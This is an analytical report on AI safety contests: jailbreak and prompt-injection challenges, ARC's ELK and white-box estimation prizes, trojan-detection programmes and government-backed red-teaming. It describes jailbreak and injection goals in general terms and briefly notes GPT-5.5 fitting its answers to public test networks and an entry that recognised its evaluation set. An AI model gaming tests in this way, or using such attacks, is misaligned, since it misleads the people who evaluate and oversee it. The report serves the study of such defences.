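Companies get a lot of work for their money in these contests because most entrants earn nothing. Anthropic's $55,000 came to about $15 for each hour people spent attacking its public demo. Microsoft paid less than three cents per submission in its first round. OpenAI's contest attracted over 5,900 participants and 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). It had ten prizes of $50,000, so fewer than one entry in 50 won anything.

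Entrants and hosts also benefit from the publicity. MCML, a research centre in Munich, announced that one of its members had finished in the top 20. Holistic AI, which won one of OpenAI's prizes, used the news to promote its software for overseeing AI systems. In *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the platform HackerOne presented the contest as evidence of what its hackers can do for companies.

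Agents of Chaos is the closest of the four contests to pure marketing. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), CrowdStrike warned that most organisations run AI agents without dedicated protection, then introduced AI Detection and Response, a type of product it sells. The rules, in *AI Unlocked* (2026), exclude employees of CrowdStrike's competitors and allow the company to use participants' names and likenesses in advertising. The prizes for the best player in each of three stages were $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000.

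The game may well teach people how agents fail, and CrowdStrike planned to keep it online for that purpose. But CrowdStrike had built the agents to be beaten, so the results are no evidence about the safety of its products or Amazon's.

### HackAPrompt and its sponsors

Companies can also fund a contest that someone else runs. Learn Prompting, which teaches people how to write instructions for language models, ran HackAPrompt in 2023 with 13 sponsors, including OpenAI and the data company Scale AI. The prizes were worth $37,500, of which $16,500 was cash and most of the rest was credit for the sponsors' services. Contestants attacked two OpenAI models and one from Google.

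The organisers avoided arguments about harm by choosing a harmless goal. Contestants had to make a model produce a specified phrase or reveal a hidden code, and software checked whether they had succeeded. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people took part and solved nine of the ten tasks within days. Prompts submitted to the leaderboard succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 8% for those tried on the practice page.

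Schulhoff and colleagues told the sponsors beforehand that they would release the data, and gave them no early access. They published more than 600,000 prompts. The paper won an award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, according to Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*. When the researchers retried successful prompts on a newer version of ChatGPT, many failed, which they took as a sign that OpenAI was working to block such attacks. They couldn't tell whether the contest had led to any of that work.

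The contest also helped attackers start careers. Valen Tagliabue, one of the 2023 winners, was the first person to pass all eight of Anthropic's questions in 2025. Learn Prompting mentions a winner who had no background in AI and now works as a red teamer with Anthropic.

OpenAI had a more prominent role in HackAPrompt 2.0, which Learn Prompting launched in 2025 with over $100,000 in prizes. The first track covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Learn Prompting divided the track's $50,000 into $15,000 for successful jailbreaks, $20,000 for the shortest ones and $15,000 for the funniest and strangest. Rewarding funny or strange jailbreaks is an odd way to look for dangerous weaknesses, though it may have kept beginners interested.

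Less of the data from the second contest seems to be public. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, HackAPrompt offers the 2023 collection and about 16,900 rows from one track of the 2025 contest. This may have nothing to do with OpenAI's larger role. The organisers could safely publish hundreds of thousands of attempts to make a chatbot repeat a silly phrase, but would have to be much more careful with successful requests for weapons instructions.

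## What have philanthropic prizes tried to buy?

Donors and non-profits in AI safety have paid for ideas that persuade a panel, benchmarks that other researchers can use, and better scores on tasks the sponsor had already defined. A company can run a contest to find faults in its own model, but a foundation has no model to repair, so it has to decide what kind of work it wants more of before it offers a prize. An idea can win a prize without anyone knowing whether it works. A prize for the best score avoids that problem, but entrants may improve the score in ways the sponsor didn't intend.

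### Ideas for getting a model to say what it knows

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the right answer.

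ARC's usual example was an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the owner sees nothing wrong. The AI may still contain information about the theft, because it had to model the theft to predict the camera image. The owner would therefore like to train a "reporter", an add-on that answers questions using that information.

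But people can only reward the reporter for answers they believe are true. A reporter that gives the answer a person would believe gets the same reward as one that tells the truth, and their answers differ only when people are fooled. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training gives the AI no reason to prefer honesty.

ARC judged each proposed training strategy by looking for a possible case, however unlikely, in which the reporter would give a bad answer even though it had the information to give a good one. Its researchers had already found such a case for every strategy of their own. A proposal that failed this test could still win money if it contained a good new idea.

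The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first batch and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of those people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. These awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal received. ARC would also have paid Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on its board.

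Nobody solved the problem. The judges mainly learned which families of ideas fail and why, and ARC planned to publish the proposals with their counterexamples. The judges also met some promising people. Sam Marks, who won the largest prize in the first batch, later joined Anthropic and helped judge OpenAI's 2025 contest. Jacob Hilton, another winner, now works at ARC and helped design its 2026 contest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes the earlier prize as "more pedagogical" than the 2026 contest.

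### Benchmarks that find or measure a problem

Larger language models usually do better on tests than smaller ones. In June 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Such a task could reveal that training pushes models towards something people don't want, and that the problem will get worse as models get larger. The organisers offered up to $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000.

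Entrants wrote sets of test questions, and the organisers ran them on models of different sizes from several developers. They considered how strongly performance fell as models got larger, whether it fell across model families, how much the task mattered and how surprising the result was. One winning task asked a model to finish a famous saying with a different word from the usual one. Larger models had memorised the saying better, so they were more likely to give the usual word.

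The organisers received more than 80 distinct submissions over two rounds. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 and kept the rest of the money because no task met the standard for the larger prizes. That was sensible, since a panel that has to spend its whole budget will lower its standards if the entries are weak.

Larger models later improved on some of the 11 winning tasks. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the tasks on a model trained with five times as much computing as the largest in the contest (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). As models grew, performance kept falling on only four tasks, while on six others it fell and then rose. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on one of the tasks. McKenzie and colleagues took the reversals as a warning against predicting the behaviour of larger models from trends among smaller ones (*Inverse Scaling*,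 2023).

The contest had rewarded a trend, which depends partly on the largest model available when the contest closes. The questions were still useful afterwards because they showed that models of a certain size fail in a particular way. That matters to a developer who deploys a model of that size, even if a bigger one would do better.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) accepted a much wider range of tests in SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks that assess or reduce risks from AI. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, funded the $250,000 in prizes. In 2025 CAIS awarded $50,000 each to three benchmarks, and five other winners shared the remaining $100,000.

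Cybench, AgentDojo and BackdoorLLM won the three first prizes. Cybench tests whether models can solve professional hacking puzzles, AgentDojo tests AI agents against indirect prompt injection, and BackdoorLLM covers trojans in language models. The judges were Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, the organiser; Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, the funder; and the computer scientists Bo Li and Zico Kolter.

It's hard to tell how much of this work the prize caused. AgentDojo and Cybench were full research projects, published in 2024 while the competition was open, and would quite possibly have been built without it. A benchmark prize is still easier to judge than a prize for ideas, because the panel can look at the finished test and other researchers can decide whether to use it.

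### A better score at estimating a network's output

ARC returned to prizes in June 2026 with the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the contest platform AIcrowd. This time it uses a formula to decide most of the awards. Contestants receive all the weights of a small neural network (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and have to estimate its average output.

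The networks haven't been trained. At launch each had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. If *X* is a list of 256 random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the layers are

*h*⁰ = *X*, and *h*ˡ = max(0, *W*ˡ*h*ˡ⁻¹) for *l* = 1, …, *L*.

Each *W*ˡ is a table of random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/256. Contestants have to estimate each last-layer neuron's average value over all possible inputs.

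The obvious method is to sample, running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so reducing the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as much computation.

For the first layer, an exact formula is better than sampling. A weighted sum of normal variables is itself normal, and if its standard deviation is σ, its average after negative values are replaced by zero is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. With σ = 1, an estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

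The second layer is harder because its inputs are lopsided and depend on one another. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The simplest cumulants are means and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. ARC's algorithm approximates the cumulants of one layer, uses them to approximate the next layer's, and continues to the last layer. The errors are small when layers are wide, but they build up with depth.

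Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy, by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. In tests at width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, and ARC set the contest at about the depth where its own method began to fail.

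#### How the scoring works

For a network of width *n*, the error is the mean squared error over the last layer,

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ(ŷᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the contestant's estimate for neuron *i* and *y*ᵢ is a reference value from a very large sampling run. The score for that network is

*s* = MSE × max(*f*, *C*/*B*),

where *C* is the computation used and *B* is the budget. A contestant's overall score is the average over many networks, and the lowest wins. An entry that exceeds the budget has its estimates replaced by zeros. The minimum factor *f* keeps people from winning with cheap, inaccurate guesses. On the contest page AIcrowd gave *f* as 0.5, while AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* gives 0.1. Published scores from the first prize round fit the lower figure.

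ARC promised at least $100,000 and then added $50,000 for an earlier round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). ARC also changed the networks twice.

| Round | Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | Budget per network (arithmetic operations) | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from late May | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1, 18 June to 31 July | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
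| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Four fifths of the prize money in each paid round goes to the three highest-scoring entries. The rest goes to the algorithm that ARC thinks adds most to its understanding. Winners must release their code under an open-source licence to collect any prize, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026).

#### From random networks to dangerous AI

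Tests are likely to miss some safety failures, either because the failures are very rare or because a highly capable system recognises the test. ARC would like to use a model's weights to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting for that to happen. Developers could then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

Wu and colleagues offer some evidence that this could work. They estimated how often a random network's output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Their relative error stayed below 30% for events as rare as about one in 570,000. That many samples would almost certainly have included no event that rare.

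*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists three things ARC would still need besides good estimators. It would have to detect the structure that training adds to a network and use it in the estimate. It would have to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which no simple formula describes. It would also need a mathematical function that scores how good or bad an output is, and nobody has written one for something like "undermines human control".

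The step from random networks to trained ones looks weakest because the contest provides no evidence about it. A random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no goals to hide. Wu and colleagues' guarantees cover only untrained networks. When they used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Hilton and colleagues admit that even tiny trained models are hard to analyse this way.

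ARC replies that a trained network contains all the mess of a random one plus some structure, so researchers who can't analyse the mess shouldn't expect to analyse both. That is a good reason to solve random networks first, but it doesn't show that the solution will work on trained ones. Several contestants asked for a contest on trained networks, but the organisers worried that entrants would use huge amounts of computing beforehand to fit a program that predicts the answers, and learn little about how the networks work.

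#### What the best entries did

ARC calls a method "mechanistic" if it derives a network's behaviour from its parts, without relying on the assumption that untested cases will resemble tested ones. Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but they allowed any method. The leading entries in the warm-up seemed to build on ARC's own algorithm, but in Phase 1, with 32 layers, variations on sampling generally did best.

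Many contestants replaced random inputs with a set of 66,048 spaced to represent the possible inputs more evenly. At least four teams built the same set. One contestant proved that, for an idealised very wide network, no fixed set of that size with positive weights could do noticeably better. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey written with AI help, collects these results.

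The organisers' plain sampling run had an error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. Team Puffi got the error down to 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about a seventh of that, by combining the spaced inputs with a mechanistic correction. The team's purely mechanistic entry reduced the error of a version of ARC's algorithm by 77% on deep networks, but its score of 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ was about two and a half times the error of plain sampling. A contestant called ednacob came first on the public leaderboard with 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ and no published explanation. jamesrahenry suspects that ednacob found a way to adapt the method to each network, which would make it the most interesting result of the round.

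AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) openly states that the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to make ARC's preferred kind of method more competitive. They changed the task because the wrong kind of method was winning, which suggests that ARC wanted something its score didn't measure. ARC had partly allowed for this with its discretionary prize. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) told contestants that ARC was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque AI-written code.

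ARC nevertheless encouraged people to use AI as much as they liked, as long as they disclosed it, because it also wanted to see how far AI could get on a well-defined research problem. One contestant reported using billions of tokens and editing no code by hand. Another listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. A third used a second model to check GPT-5.5's work and caught GPT-5.5 fitting its answers to the public test networks.

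#### A counter that contestants could cheat

The organisers count arithmetic operations with their own software, so that nobody can win just by using a faster computer. Hilton and colleagues warned at the start that this counter was "definitely hackable" and left contestants responsible for not cheating it. The counter also had a bug. A contestant called mliston found that it undercounted the arithmetic in certain operations, which roughly doubled the amount of sampling an entry could do. mliston reported the bug and didn't select the affected entry for judging, although it had ranked eleventh.

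In August the organisers rescored the public leaderboard and removed the top two entries, whose errors were far lower than any published method could explain. jamesrahenry found no public explanation for the removal. Another contestant, marius_binner, had noted in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that one entry used varying amounts of computation on the 50 public test networks but exactly the same amount on each of the 50 private ones. This suggests that the program recognised the public networks.

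AIcrowd responded in Phase 2 by banning computation outside the counter, adding automated and human checks of the code, and cutting daily submissions from 50 to 10 per team. It was still rerunning the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks when Phase 2 opened, so the Phase 1 leaderboard wasn't the final ranking. It planned to announce the Phase 2 winners on 15 November.

#### The counterexample of December 2026

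On 4 December ARC gave up on a related attempt to turn its goal into a formal score. ARC defines "mechanistic" only informally, but its researchers had conjectured that some mechanistic method can always beat random sampling by at least a small margin. If so, they might have found mechanistic methods by searching for anything that beat sampling by that margin, a kind of search AI systems are good at. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof-checking software Lean.

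ARC still believes its weaker principle, that a mechanistic method can always at least match sampling. It described the counterexample as only a small setback for its overall research. But one person had spent about a year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues called that a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. They also pointed out that carefully spaced sampling often beats random sampling by the same margin without being mechanistic. Phase 1 had demonstrated this in practice a few months earlier.

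### What the FTX collapse did to prizes

Contestants do the work before they are paid, so they depend on the donor still having the money when the contest ends. In 2022 FTX's Future Fund quickly became one of the largest funders of AI safety. In September it announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on the future of AI. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, while the contest was still open, and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

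Open Philanthropy, the main remaining funder, rescued part of this work. It apparently took over the prizes for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, and in 2023 it ran its own essay contest on similar questions, offering $225,000 in total. The top prizes were $50,000, one thirtieth of the top prizes the Future Fund had advertised. People who had written essays for the first contest could enter the second, but they had had no guarantee that anyone would replace the first.

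FTX's bankruptcy also affected money that recipients already had. ARC returned a $1.25 million grant from FTX's foundation because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023 the managers of the bankrupt company investigated $6.5 million that CAIS had received.

The rescue also left the field more dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. A contest organiser whose idea didn't appeal to its staff had few other funders to approach.

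### Who pays for prizes in 2026

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, remains a major funder of AI safety. Schmidt Sciences is another, and it funds prizes as well as grants, as it did with SafeBench. The largest recent offer for interpretability came from a company, the AI start-up Martian, which announced a $1 million prize in December 2025 with an emphasis on models that write code. By comparison, the academic organizers of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge had hoped for $500 in prize money per track.

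The AI developers behind Gray Swan's October contest also put up $300,000 for two weeks of prompt injection, twice the main prize money for both paid rounds of ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge. The developers would get attacks to use against their next models, whereas ARC may need many years to find out whether its estimates help to make any model safer. Research that takes so long to show results needs a patient funder. ARC has found one outside philanthropy in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which Wu and colleagues credit with funding for the work behind ARC's challenge.

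## What changes when a government backs the contest?

A government can back a contest by setting its task, hosting it, paying for it, judging it or lending it the government's name. Companies and foundations can do these things too, but few could spend tens of millions of dollars on prizes or keep one contest going for four years. Some governments have done all five for a single event and others only one, so "government-backed" can describe very different contests.

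| What the government does | Example | What this lets it influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the task | IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI rounds from 2020 to 2024 | Which failures researchers study |
| Hosts | NIST ran the TrojAI entries on its own machines | Who sees the secret test data |
| Pays | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered $22.5 million in its semifinal and final | Who can afford to take part |
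| Judges | The UK AI Security Institute ruled on appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, with its 1.8 million attempts | Which disputed results count |
| Lends its name | The White House backed a 2023 event with 2,244 participants | Which companies turn up, and how much attention they get |

### Four years of looking for trojans

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 to develop software that could detect trojans planted in finished AI models. Organisations often get models from outside suppliers and never see the training data, so IARPA concentrated on methods that inspect the model itself. It hired research teams to develop these methods and let outsiders compete on the same public leaderboard.

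*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of the hidden test, run by NIST. For each round, NIST trained a set of clean and trojaned models, published some of them and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained files, and NIST ran each file on a virtual machine with no network connection, then posted the score. This prevented teams from inspecting the secret models by hand and submitting their own answers as a detector's output. NIST also ran the detectors on the published models, because a detector that did much better on those had probably learned their quirks.

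The arrangement was hard on the teams, since research code often works only when its author runs it. But it let IARPA keep up with changes in the field. The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020, moved on to text, reinforcement learning and malware detection, and reached large language models in 2024. In the last year, IARPA also asked teams to remove trojans.

Changes between rounds showed which methods kept working. Analysing statistics of a model's parameters, the approach that won the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, did best on small models and got worse as models grew. Searching backwards for the trigger needed more computing power but was arguably more successful in the later rounds. Many detectors depended on details of the round they were built for. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

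The evaluators got one of their most useful results from models that NIST had left out of the contest. In the 2024 language-model round, NIST admitted a trojaned model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time, although an attacker who can try a trigger thousands of times doesn't need it to be that reliable. Four teams achieved perfect scores. When the evaluators tried those teams' detectors on models with less reliable trojans, the worst result was about as good as guessing. They had only 12 such models, and in an earlier round on question answering, most detectors had lost very little accuracy in the same kind of test. Still, the perfect scores partly reflected NIST's decision about which trojans to include.

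Reese and colleagues say nobody can be sure of having removed a trojan completely, and they consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models. Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit like planted trojans. TrojAI didn't cover AI agents or models with more than seven billion parameters, and fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped.

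IARPA's managers, the evaluators and the contestants wrote the report together, so their claim that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research deserves less weight than their admissions of failure.

### What DARPA bought with its prizes

DARPA spent far more on prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. Teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The contest aimed to help defenders keep up with attackers who also use AI. It was a safety contest only in a broad sense, because it used AI as a tool and didn't test the safety of the AI itself.

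The organisers cut 42 entrants to seven in August 2024, and DARPA (2024) promised each finalist $2 million. A year later the top three won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Few university groups could have spent two years on an entry for the few hundred dollars that some academic contests offer.

#### How the final worked

For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that these couldn't have been in a language model's training data. Each finalist's system then ran on its own for about 143 hours.

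The organisers based the points on how much of a developer's time each answer would save (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). A system earned 1 to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw existed and 3 to 6 for a repair. It could earn up to 7 more by correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose up to 7 by linking them wrongly. Last-minute answers earned half as much as immediate ones.

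The organisers also multiplied each system's score on a task by a factor that depended on its accuracy. The examples that Zhang and colleagues give fit the formula

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of the system's submissions on that task that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. This let teams take some risks without rewarding those who flooded developers with bad reports. Theori, a security company, had more points than Trail of Bits before these deductions but lost 16.3 points to them and finished third, 8.7 points behind. The difference between second and third prize was $1.5 million.

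#### How to read the results

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal they had found 37% and repaired 25%. These combined totals don't show how well any one system did. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

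The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and found that the systems had repaired 12 of them. These flaws are probably the best evidence that the contest produced something useful, because nobody had designed them to suit the contestants.

The ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, but much of the gap came from crashes. Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because Wireshark filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. Another finalist, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before its system failed permanently.

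Zhang and colleagues later tried some basic methods on the same flaws in a laboratory. They concluded that a system applying those methods reliably would have finished in the top three. DARPA had good reason to reward reliability because it wanted tools that work outside a laboratory. Someone choosing a research method would need a different test.

The laboratory trials also showed that an automatic judge can easily accept a bad repair. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced 53 repairs that passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found that 20 were wrong. Some of the 20 stopped the program from crashing without fixing the underlying error.

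Several authors belonged to the winning team, others worked for the company that organised the contest, and Team Atlanta helped pay for the study. They do report the winning team's failures, such as its system silently doing nothing on the tasks for one Java program.

#### The AI companies' part

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and each donated $350,000 in credits for its models, or $50,000 per finalist. Microsoft provided cloud credits for the semifinal. In the final, about 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams adapted open models, but only one ended up using them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the limited use of open models to the cost and uncertainty of adapting them. The free credits can only have made commercial models more attractive.

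The companies risked little because nobody was ranking their models or trying to break them, and they got a public demonstration that their products can help defenders. The public also got the systems, because DARPA required all seven finalists to release them as open-source software. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million to help put them into use. But small software projects may struggle to afford to run them, since each team had $85,000 of cloud computing for the final.

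### The White House at DEF CON

At the Generative Red Team Challenge in August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, used laptops to try to make chatbots misbehave. AI Village, which runs a section of the convention, organised the challenge with the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, participants tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the testing platform, and Microsoft also took part.

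The White House mainly contributed its authority. It had announced in May that leading companies would submit their models to a public test, which made it awkward for any of them to stay away. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove of its science office then described the event as the first public assessment of its kind. No government body wrote the tasks or scored the answers.

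Participants picked challenges worth different numbers of points, on subjects such as political misinformation, demographic bias, security and claims of sentience. Each session lasted 50 minutes. The 2,244 participants sent more than 165,000 messages, or about 74 each.

The organisers published their full report in April 2024, nearly eight months later. They found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them say something false. The judges accepted 76% of the submitted attempts to get arithmetic errors and 61% of those to get false claims about geography. Participants chose which conversations to submit, so these percentages don't show how often a chatbot makes such mistakes in ordinary use. By the time the report came out, the companies had had time to replace or update the models, which made the findings less useful to anyone choosing between chatbots.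 ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* welcomed the report as a change from isolated stories about AI going wrong, but noted that it didn't settle how common such problems are.

#### Was it theatre?

Michael Feffer and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Their argument applies easily to DEF CON. A visitor with 50 minutes and no training is unlikely to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and models' poor arithmetic was already well known in 2023. The companies could also say they had opened their models to public attack, without promising any specific fixes.

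Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told CyberScoop that the organisers had a different purpose, which was to study "the complexity of the interaction of this technology with human beings". On this view, the untrained visitors were an advantage, because chatbots also harm people who aren't trying to break them. A weapons specialist may never notice that a chatbot gives confident but false legal advice.

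That is a good defence of inviting the public, but it doesn't answer the complaint about depth. The following year's event came closer to answering it. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls that event "less flashy and more procedural". Participants examined one model instead of eight and practised reporting flaws properly, using Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect was the government's contribution that year, and it probably did more for the quality of the results than White House publicity had the year before.

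### What the institutes did for Gray Swan, and what they got

UK AISI played a much larger part in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest than the White House did at DEF CON. It sponsored the contest, ruled on appeals and gave the contest its name. It also lists the resulting paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, among its own research. When the US AI Safety Institute joined as a co-judge in the last week, Gray Swan said this would help ensure "fairness and transparency".

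In the later contest on indirect prompt injection, the US institute's successor, CAISI, helped design the analysis and was to receive data in return, including the participants' attack strategies. It planned to use the data to improve its own security tests and advise on future contests.

The attacks are valuable because older ones stop working as developers train their models to resist them. A government that tests new models only with published attacks will therefore tend to overestimate their safety. Because UK AISI and CAISI received the attacks on every model, they can compare rival companies' weaknesses in a way the companies themselves cannot.

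Gray Swan and its sponsors got official approval for the contest and help from government scientists. Outsiders have to rely on that approval because they can't see most of the attacks. CAISI also has an interest in how countries compare. In its account of the contest, it cited its earlier finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. Because of that interest, Chinese developers would probably prefer a different evaluator, though the finding may well be right.

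### Contests in Asia and Europe

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority hosted a red-teaming challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, one of the DEF CON organisers. The challenge brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, and others took part online. They looked for cultural stereotypes in Claude, Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for South-East Asian languages. They worked in regional languages as well as English, which matters because a company that tests only in English can easily miss an insult in Thai or Tamil.

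AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, helped run a more technical contest, the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs. In the first track, teams wrote programs that automatically attack language models, and in the second they worked on defences.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Korean company AIM Intelligence organised The Judgement Day, a red-teaming contest, in 2026. Most such contests reward people for making a model do something it should refuse. This one also had a track for making a model fail to act when it should, for example by not raising the alarm about a disease outbreak. Such a failure may kill people in settings like a hospital or a dam.

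For AIM Intelligence's *The Judgement Day*, the organisers asked the public to write scenarios and offered $50 for each one they accepted. They asked for realistic systems and regulations, and for new kinds of failure rather than copies of existing tests. Contributors kept the right to use their ideas elsewhere, and the organisers planned to release the scenarios as a public benchmark that credited the contributors by name.

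The contest ran from 6 April to 31 May. AIM's *Red Team Arena* (2026) lists eight scenarios, including emergency triage, aircraft maintenance and flood control, and five models to attack in each. Contestants could use sound, images, video or documents as well as text.

In every scenario the model had to choose exactly one action from a short list, so a program could score the result without deciding whether a reply was harmful. This avoids relying on an unreliable judge, which causes trouble in other contests. The organisers also asked for neutral action names, because a model would easily avoid an option called "commit fraud". But the multiple-choice format limits what the contest can detect, since a model that picks the right action may still give dangerous advice in its explanation, and real agents rarely get a list of options with one correct answer.

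China has run at least one large public test. In 2025 its national computer emergency response centre had security researchers attack AI products from Chinese companies. They reported 281 flaws, 177 of them specific to large AI models. The test was closer to a national bug bounty than to a research contest. It gave the state a list of weaknesses in competing companies' products, much like the one UK AISI and CAISI got from Gray Swan.

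The European Union has spent contest money on building models. In its 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge, four companies shared €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time to develop language models. For safety testing, the European Commission has preferred to hire contractors, and in 2025 it advertised about €9 million of such work. A contract lets the Commission specify exactly what it needs to enforce its AI law, but gives outsiders less chance to propose ideas it hasn't considered.

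### The range that fell on first use

UK AISI also builds its own tests. It doesn't invite the public to compete in them, but they work like a benchmark that only UK AISI scores. Its cyber ranges test whether an AI model can break into simulated company networks without human help. Developers give UK AISI early access, so it can test a model before release and with the safeguards switched off, which the organisers of a public contest could rarely arrange.

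In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. The UK AI Security Institute later reported that a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, so the institute needed a harder test.

It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company with sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy's designers followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network and left no deliberate way in, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

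UK AISI published the results on 1 December:

| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
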